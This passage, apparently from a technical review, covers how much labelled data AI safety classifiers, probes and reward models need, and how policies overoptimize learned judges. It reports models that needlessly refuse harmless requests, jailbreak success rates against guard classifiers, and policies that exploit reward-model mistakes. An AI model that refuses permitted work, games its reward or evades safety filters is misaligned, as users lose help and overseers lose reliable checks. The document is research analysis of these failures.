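| ToxicChat (real conversations) | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Each company's classifier scored higher than the other's on data labelled by its own company's rules, and both scored much lower on ToxicChat, which follows neither company's rules. Part of that drop may be due to ToxicChat's smaller share of harmful prompts, which lowers the AUPRC of any imperfect classifier.

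The number of examples in a category didn't predict how well Llama Guard learned it. The dataset had only 89 self-harm prompts, of which about 67 would have gone into training, yet the model scored 0.842 on that category. It scored 0.692 on sexual content, which had three times as many prompts. These scores are rough, since only about 22 self-harm prompts were left for testing.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained another classifier with 7 billion parameters on 86,759 items, eight times as many. Most were synthetic, and GPT-4 checked the labels on many of them. On a sample of 500, GPT-4 agreed with people 92% of the time about whether a prompt was harmful and 82% of the time about whether a response was.

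WildGuard's training data included many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On the researchers' jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 85.5%, compared with 32.6% for Llama Guard. On plain prompts, WildGuard scored 91.7% and Llama Guard scored 70.5%.

The coverage of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Prompts from real conversations made up only 1,888 of WildGuard's training items, about 2%, but removing them lowered its ToxicChat score by 10.3 points. Removing the much larger group of plain synthetic examples slightly improved its detection of harmful prompts on WildGuard's own test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) still uses WildGuard's data and ToxicChat, along with a third dataset, to train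 three separate versions of a new classifier.

### Written rules and synthetic data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaced much of the labelling with written rules. They wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote prompts in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers added translations, paraphrases, machine-written jailbreak attempts and a pool of harmless text, and trained classifiers on the combined data.

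The first version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for practical use. The researchers then listed many more kinds of permitted content, varied the data further and reset the thresholds. Under the same rules, the false-positive rate fell to about 1.7%.

With narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons, the classifiers caused 19 more refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Detection kept improving as the researchers added synthetic data, so the classifiers benefited from having many labels, even though the labels were easy to produce.

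Rules are most useful where harmful and harmless requests look alike. For example, a woman who suspects her partner put spyware on her phone needs answers that mention the same apps as a request for help installing spyware. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose constitution states what to block in each area and which legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism and support for victims.

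Synthetic data can also teach a classifier to rely on particular words. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o was asked directly for examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, the examples relied too heavily on specific words. The researchers had to ask for a variety of situations first. Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models also rely too heavily on specific words, but with the GPT-4o examples the fault was in the data.

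### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the language model it monitors. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are learned. With 4,096 activations from one layer, it has 4,097 numbers to learn. It is almost the same as the linear reward model, but it is trained on absolute labels.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) screened every exchange with a linear probe and sent only suspicious ones to a second stage, which combined a probe with a separate language model. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used less than a fortieth as much computation as the baseline classifier.

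In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

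Probes save computation, but the demands on training data remain. Kramár and colleagues found that probes of the usual designs, when trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones. A new design largely fixed this, but broad generalization also required training on varied kinds of prompt. Their methods didn't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### A few hundred safe responses

A policy can change its behaviour after training on far fewer examples than these classifiers used. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe response, usually a refusal, that GPT-3.5 wrote and the researchers reviewed.

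Without any safety examples in the training data, 44 of 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with just 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. General ability didn't decline on standard benchmarks.

Adding more safety examples also made the model too cautious. The researchers asked 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave needlessly cautious responses to more than half of them. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind. A policy trained mostly on harmful requests and refusals learns to refuse, but it sees few examples of when it should answer.

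Policies trained on safe responses to questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied more often with harmful instructions than policies trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. A few hundred examples therefore made policies much safer on requests that resembled them, but helped less on others.

### Turning rules into a reward

Rule-based rewards are another way to get a policy to respond safely with few human labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split OpenAI's instructions for human raters into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

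$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are mostly the grader's probabilities and the $w_i$ are learned weights. The written rules say which of two synthetic responses is better, and the weights minimize

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

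Suppose the helpfulness model gives the spyware instructions a reward of 2 and the four-word refusal a reward of 0, so the loss is 3. Adding a weight of 1.5 for "refuses" and −1.5 for "complies" raises the refusal's total to 1.5, lowers the instructions' total to 0.5, and reduces the loss to 0.

Each type of response has only about 20 weights, and around 300 prompts per type were enough to fit them. People labelled only 518 responses, but they labelled every relevant statement for each one, making roughly 7,600 yes-or-no judgements. The researchers used these labels to improve the grader's instructions. Neither count includes the helpfulness data or the labels used to train the moderation model that found the 6,700 safety prompts.

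For comparison, experienced annotators rated four responses to each of those prompts, or about 26,800 in all, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these ratings together with the helpfulness data. Human evaluators then judged the resulting policies:

| Training | Responses with no unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
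| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human ratings. The score treats an unsafe response and a needless refusal as equally bad. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the policy trained with rule-based rewards gave unsafe responses 4.0% of the time, about 22 times as often as the policy trained with human ratings. These figures come from the same kind of grader that supplied the reward. The ratio was about four when measured with two other classifiers.

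Much of the extra refusing came from gaps in the human ratings. In the first run, the policy scored perfectly on safety but refused every safe request in the evaluation. The data had too few low ratings for refusals of safe requests, so the researchers had to fix it. In another test, they cut the human data to 518 responses, and the policy did only slightly worse on both measures than one trained on the full set. Most of the 26,800 ratings therefore seem to have added little, although different people labelled the two kinds of data.

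### A filter against a safer policy

These dataset sizes suggest that a policy can learn to respond safely from fewer examples than a classifier needs to recognize harm. Five hundred demonstrations is about a twentieth of Llama Guard's training set. But Llama Guard may not have needed all 10,500 of its labels, and the classifiers and policies were tested differently.

Rao and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same test, using Tulu 2, an open chat model. They either filtered its inputs and outputs with WildGuard or used a version of the model with extra safety tuning. The test had 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts written in the same style.

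| System | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Tulu 2 with the filter | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Safety-tuned Tulu 2 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Safety-tuned Tulu 2 with the filter | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The filter and the safety tuning reduced successful attacks by almost the same amount. The filter refused 0.4% of harmless prompts and the safety tuning refused 1.2%, but that is a difference of only two prompts. The test also favored both methods, because each had trained on jailbreaks made with the same tool as the test prompts.

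Combining the filter with the safety-tuned model worked better than using either alone, but the gain was limited because the two tended to fail on the same prompts. The filter let through about 3% of the attacks that worked on the original model. If it had also let through 3% of those that worked on the safety-tuned model, only 0.07% of attacks would have succeeded, a tenth of the actual figure. Some of the prompts that got past both may have been mislabeled, in which case answering them was not a failure.

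In Anthropic's test, the classifiers reduced harmful answers much more than safety training did. Sharma and colleagues sampled prompts that hired attackers had tried. About 16% obtained harmful detail from a model not trained to refuse, and 14% did from the ordinary model with safety training. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The attackers had worked against the ordinary model guarded by classifiers, so both the model's refusals and the classifiers had already shaped their prompts.

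### What pretraining supplies

Classifiers and policies can both learn from small datasets because they have already learned most of what they need in pretraining. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change the model and keep the labels fixed. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes, using instructions tuned on the same 518 responses. The smallest grader judged 43.8% of the statements correctly, while the largest, which had taken about 100,000 times as much computation to train, judged 93.6% correctly.

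Earlier safety labels can also reduce the number of new ones needed. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat and found that with a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, it performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. Llama Guard's earlier labels followed different rules, but much of what it had learned from them applied to the new task.

Policies benefit in the same way. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful instructions into questions about the model's opinion. The model trained without safety examples often complied when told to write a reason for a prejudiced claim, but it usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it believed the claim. It could already recognize prejudice in some form, so a few hundred safety examples may only have taught it to use that ability when following instructions.

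The size of a fine-tuning dataset is therefore a poor measure of how hard a task is, and a few hundred examples might not be enough for a kind of harm that rarely appears in the pretraining text.

### Rare harm and false alarms

When harmful outputs are rare, a classifier can score well in testing and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose it detects 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 outputs include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

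The classifier is the same in every row of this table:

| Harmful outputs | Accuracy | F1 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.0% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 65% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 16% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 2% | 0.9% |

Accuracy hardly changes because it mostly counts harmless outputs. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) cites tests on real data in which language-model moderators rarely flagged acceptable content but caught as few as 43.1% of complex violations. Most safety test sets are closer to the first row, with a large share of harmful examples, so their F1 scores are a poor guide to how many flags would be correct in use.

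Developers work hard to reduce false alarms because even a low flag rate can produce mostly mistakes. In a million exchanges, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 flags and a rate of 0.05% means 500. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were about building weapons, at most 10 of those 500 flags could be correct.

A second stage helps because a larger share of the exchanges it checks are harmful. Suppose a first stage that uses little compute passes on 10% of exchanges, including 99% of the harmful ones. The share that are harmful then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, and if the classifier above checks the exchanges passed on, about half of its flags are right. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but the Tulu 2 results suggest that safeguards often make the same ones.

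Rarity also makes training data laborious to collect. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, people labelling random outputs would need to read about 1,000 to find one harmful example. They would need to read only about 12 if they labelled just the outputs that the classifier flags, but they would never see the harmful outputs it misses, which are the most useful for training it. *FLAME* (2025) describes an active learning method by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI that chooses examples for both uncertainty and variety, and uses redundancy to capture rare events. Variety may help labellers find harmful outputs that the current classifier confidently marks as safe.

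### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no failures still leaves room for a sizable failure rate. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each random trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a policy is very safe can take far more data than making it safer. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. Even 30,000 is nearly three times the number of examples that Llama Guard trained on, and 30 to 60 times the number that Bianchi and colleagues needed to make their policy much safer.

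Published tests are usually much smaller. Human evaluators found no unsafe responses from OpenAI's policy, but they saw only 353 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe responses could still have been close to 1%. They labeled only 70 of those prompts as calling for a firm refusal, so the rate for such requests could have been as high as about 4%.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets a classifier's threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier catches all of them. The paper evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. If the threshold were set from 100 random harmful records, a new harmful record would still have about a 1% chance of scoring below it, and we could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was under 3%.

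Comparing two very safe systems is just as hard. Cunningham and colleagues report that hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older system and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one, less than half the rate. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each vulnerability turned up independently, a gap at least this large in the newer system's favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Attackers' queries aren't independent, though, because people build on what has worked before.

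The 30,000 trials must also resemble the use the claim describes. To show that a policy mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, a developer has to test it on 30,000 harmful requests. If 1 in 1,000 exchanges contains such a request, collecting them would take 30 million random exchanges. Writing the requests is quicker, but the result then covers only the kinds of request the writers thought of.

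Somebody must also judge the responses. If a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate judged them, people would still have to check about 300 harmless responses by hand. Its 5% miss rate would raise the number of trials only to about 31,500, provided the misses are random. Human judgement is also limited, since three annotators reached only moderate agreement about which responses in WildGuard's test set were harmful. When people disagree about far more than 1 response in 10,000, a failure rate that low depends on whose labels one uses.

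## What happens when a policy is optimized against a learned judge

A judge's rare mistakes do more damage when developers use its scores to choose responses, because they are more likely to keep responses it scores too highly. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly, but 1 response in 1,000 is bad and gets the highest score. The reward model would be right on about 99.8% of random pairs of responses.

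Best-of-N sampling picks a bad response whenever the N samples include one, and the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^N$. The last column of this table assumes that the true quality of ordinary responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a bad response has a quality of −5.

| Samples (N) | Chance of picking a bad response | KL divergence | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
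| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 8.2 | −5.0 |

The average score from the judge rises with every extra sample, but true quality rises at first and then collapses. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$. If a response scores higher than a share $u$ of all responses, best-of-N makes it $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives the formula.

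More comparisons could fix this flaw. Among 10,000 random comparisons, about 20 would include a bad response, which might be enough to teach the reward model to score such responses low. But if only 1 response in a million were bad, 10,000 comparisons would have about a 2% chance of including at least one, while a search through a million samples would still have a 63% chance of finding one. So a policy that searches harder needs a reward model trained on more comparisons, unless the reward model can learn about the flaw from other responses. In the linear case, too, one unlucky vote on a poorly covered feature was enough to make the highest-scoring response harmful.

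### True reward rises, then falls

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000 pairs and optimized policies against the proxies.

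With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-N, $\alpha$ is the rate at which true reward first improves, and $\beta$ determines how soon it starts to fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, true reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. By a KL divergence of 25, the gain is gone. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak reward and move the peak to a KL divergence of 25. Reaching that would take about 200 billion samples, so overoptimization would no longer be a practical problem for best-of-N.

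Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then checked that it still held for $N$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't be used as a limit for the other.

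Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, which makes them more robust to optimization. A larger policy gained less, because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly reassuring about policies that are larger than their judges, although the researchers tried only two policy sizes. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't raise the true reward at a given KL divergence, so in this experiment it gave little of the protection that Zhu and colleagues hoped for. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

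Gao and colleagues think true reward falls because of responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If noise and true quality both follow bell curves with equal variance, a response that scores 3 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better, so choosing higher scores still improves quality.

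With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher true reward and less overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many did much better. The reward models lacked information about the true reward, which extra training steps couldn't supply.

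The gold reward model is itself an imperfect measure of what people want, and the experiment counts exploiting its errors as success. With real human labels, true quality could therefore fall sooner than these curves suggest.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these policies' win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

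### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for the total gain instead. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL divergence allowed and $s$ the standard deviation of true reward, the best possible gain is roughly

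$$s\sqrt{2\min(K, \ln M)}$$

This leaves out a factor for how many of the compared responses are relevant to each prompt. The proof treats each response's reward as an independent draw from a bell curve. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others, a policy can't do better than choosing the best of those $2M$. The best of that many draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ standard deviations above average.

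Under this rule, comparisons have steeply diminishing returns. When $\ln M$ is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer with 100 would need 100 million. The rule also implies that each doubling of the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence, so in best-of-N the number of samples can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

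The assumption of independence is hard to accept because reward models are useful only if they generalize to responses that nobody compared, so the case for the rule depends on the experiment. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

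For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish it from the proposed rule using this proxy alone. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. Returns clearly diminish, but the reason isn't clear, because the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may have come from the variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might have achieved more.

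### The judge with the better test score

In these experiments, policies were generally better when the reward model was larger or trained on more labels. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts policy quality less reliably, as the results for POLAR suggested. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that choosing a judge by this accuracy can lead to the worse policy.

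The policies were trained to write short stories. The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-Only" judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to reply with just A or B. "Thinking" judges learned by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

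At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs of human stories. The researchers then used both kinds for online DPO, in which the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge picked the better one. They measured the results with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The table gives the highest rating reached with an Answer-Only judge minus the highest reached with a Thinking judge, according to the gold judge:

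| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-Only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training against the less accurate judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the difference excludes zero. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

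The same reversal appeared within a single judge's training. A Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Policies trained by Thinking judges also lost more of their gains. By the end of training, they had fallen an average of 130 points from their peaks, compared with 60 for policies trained by Answer-Only judges. In one run, the policy and its Thinking judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained by a judge that was the same model without any judge training had a slightly higher gold rating, 542.

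One reason, the researchers hypothesize, may be that the Thinking judges' reasoning worked on human stories but became unreliable on the stories that policies learned to write. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the cause.

The gold judge may also have favoured the Answer-Only judges, because it was itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model and could share some of their biases. A different, much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the Answer-Only story in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line. A reader who saw many of them would probably object, but the gold judge compared only two stories at a time. The result is therefore weak evidence that training against Answer-Only judges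 produces better writing, though it is still good evidence that held-out accuracy can fail to predict which judge trains the better policy.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues also found that increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, they averaged the five highest gold ratings of each run. With Answer-Only judges, this average rose from 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,513 for 8 billion and 1,630 for 14 billion. Thinking judges improved less steadily, and the average fell from 1,488 for 8 billion to 1,437 for 14 billion.

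In the summarization experiment, by contrast, reward models of different sizes selected about equally good summaries. That experiment used best-of-N with at most 25 samples, a KL divergence of about 2.3, while Raychev and colleagues trained their policies for hundreds of steps. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, so size mattered only through $\beta$, whose effect grows as the policy moves away from its start. This suggests that small and large reward models may be about equally good at choosing among 25 summaries but differ a great deal once long training has led a policy to exploit their mistakes. Stories may also be harder to judge than summaries.

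This result weakens whatever evidence the earlier one gave that the reward is simple. Still, Raychev and colleagues warn that the benefit of large judges doesn't show that judging answers is inherently harder than producing them. A parameter count measures a model's capacity and, indirectly, what it learned in pretraining, not the difficulty of a task. Larger policies also helped. In a rough statistical fit to the Answer-Only runs, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of about 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of about 136. The researchers didn't vary the number of labels, so the results don't show whether more labels would have let a smaller judge catch up. They also didn't test safety.

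### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Suppose a policy refuses the spyware request with probability $p$ and otherwise gives instructions, and the refusal's reward is higher by $\Delta$. Reinforcement learning with small steps then raises the log-odds of refusing at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$.

| Chance of refusing now | Reward gap | Rate of learning |
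|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |

The reward model is right in all three cases, but the policy learns 100 times more slowly in the second and 250 times more slowly in the third. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix the second case. Developers usually adjust rewards to a common scale, but this doesn't help if the reward model's scores vary widely among responses the policy never writes and are nearly equal among those it does write.

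*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises by a factor of 10. The paper also proves that which of two reward models is the better teacher can depend on the starting policy, since the variance depends on what each policy writes.

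To test this, the researchers used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained other reward models on its labels for responses from the policy, from other models, or from a mixture of the two. They also built a version of the true reward that kept every ranking, and so was perfectly accurate, but had smaller gaps between scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
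|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage didn't last, because true reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models and could start to fall.

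After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, but this is weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were only a few models and the compressed one was built to be both accurate and slow.

Low variance mainly slows training, and a developer can make up for it by training longer, without collecting more labels. It doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. It also can't directly explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, whose judges gave verdicts instead of scores.

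### Fresh labels for changing responses

The table also shows a problem with standard tests of reward models, which use responses from many sources. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the three learned ones shown at judging such responses, but the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like this one worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimization. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal in a preliminary test for GRAM. Ordinary reward models, which return a score, did better than judges that answer "A" or "B" on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data.

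The mismatch grows as training changes the policy's responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites a set of experiments in which reinforcement learning more than doubled the average response length. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would help, but it requires paying for labels again and keeping their quality steady over a long period.

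Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula. They assume that a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a newly trained reward model for each, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, and that the distances add up. The final true reward is then higher by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, one stage gives a true reward of 3.1, two give 5.2 and four give 7.3. Doubling the number of stages adds about 2.1 each time. If every stage needs an equal number of new comparisons, each further gain of this size takes twice as many new labels as the one before. The researchers expect the formula to fail for very short stages, and they didn't test it.

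Lang and colleagues retrained the reward model on the policy's responses without collecting new human labels. They sampled ten responses to each instruction and grouped them by meaning. If one group was large enough, they took a response from it as the preferred one and a response from outside it as the rejected one. They added these pairs to the original 10,000 human comparisons, retrained the reward model and then trained a new policy. People preferred the new policy's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, up from 55.1% for the earlier policy. With 805 test instructions, a difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, although a simulated judge also preferred the new policy on all three test sets.

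The method relies on the most common answer being good, which is often a reasonable assumption for factual questions. But if a policy gives spyware instructions in eight of ten responses and refuses in the other two, the method would label the instructions as preferred and the refusals as rejected. People would still have to label the cases where the policy usually does the wrong thing, and these cases matter most for safety.

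### Being right in the worst case

Optimization can make a judge's rarest mistakes common, so a robust judge has to be right almost everywhere. Research on image classifiers suggests that this can take much more data than being right on average. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study this in a simple model with two classes. Each example has many very noisy features, each of which leans slightly one way in one class and the opposite way in the other. An attacker can shift every feature of a new example by a small amount.

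Suppose there are a million features, each of which leans toward the correct label by 1 on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 10. A classifier can use a single labelled example as its weights and score new examples by how well they line up with it. Each weight is mostly noise, but over a million features the noise mostly cancels, and the classifier is right on practically every ordinary example. Now suppose an attacker shifts each feature by 0.5 in whichever direction hurts the classifier most. The errors in the weights then add up instead of cancelling, and the classifier is wrong almost every time. If it used the average of 25 labelled examples as its weights, it would be right almost every time even under attack.

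Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in their model, every learning method needs more examples to resist attacks than to reach ordinary accuracy. For attacks of a fixed size, the number needed to resist them grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. In their experiments on photographed house numbers, accuracy on ordinary images also stopped improving with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained to resist attacks got about 87% of ordinary test images right but only 47% of attacked ones, even though it had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly.

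The number of extra training examples needed depends on the data and the classifier. In a second model, where every feature is either −1 or 1, rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any small shift, and one example is again enough. This may be why networks resist attacks fairly well on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

These numbers don't carry over to language models, because a policy doesn't attack a reward model by nudging a million features by a fixed amount. But the proof covers more than deliberate attacks. It uses a single shift for each class, which works against every classifier trained on the same examples. A change in the data can therefore do the same damage even if nobody aimed it at a particular classifier, and training a policy also changes the data that its reward model scores.

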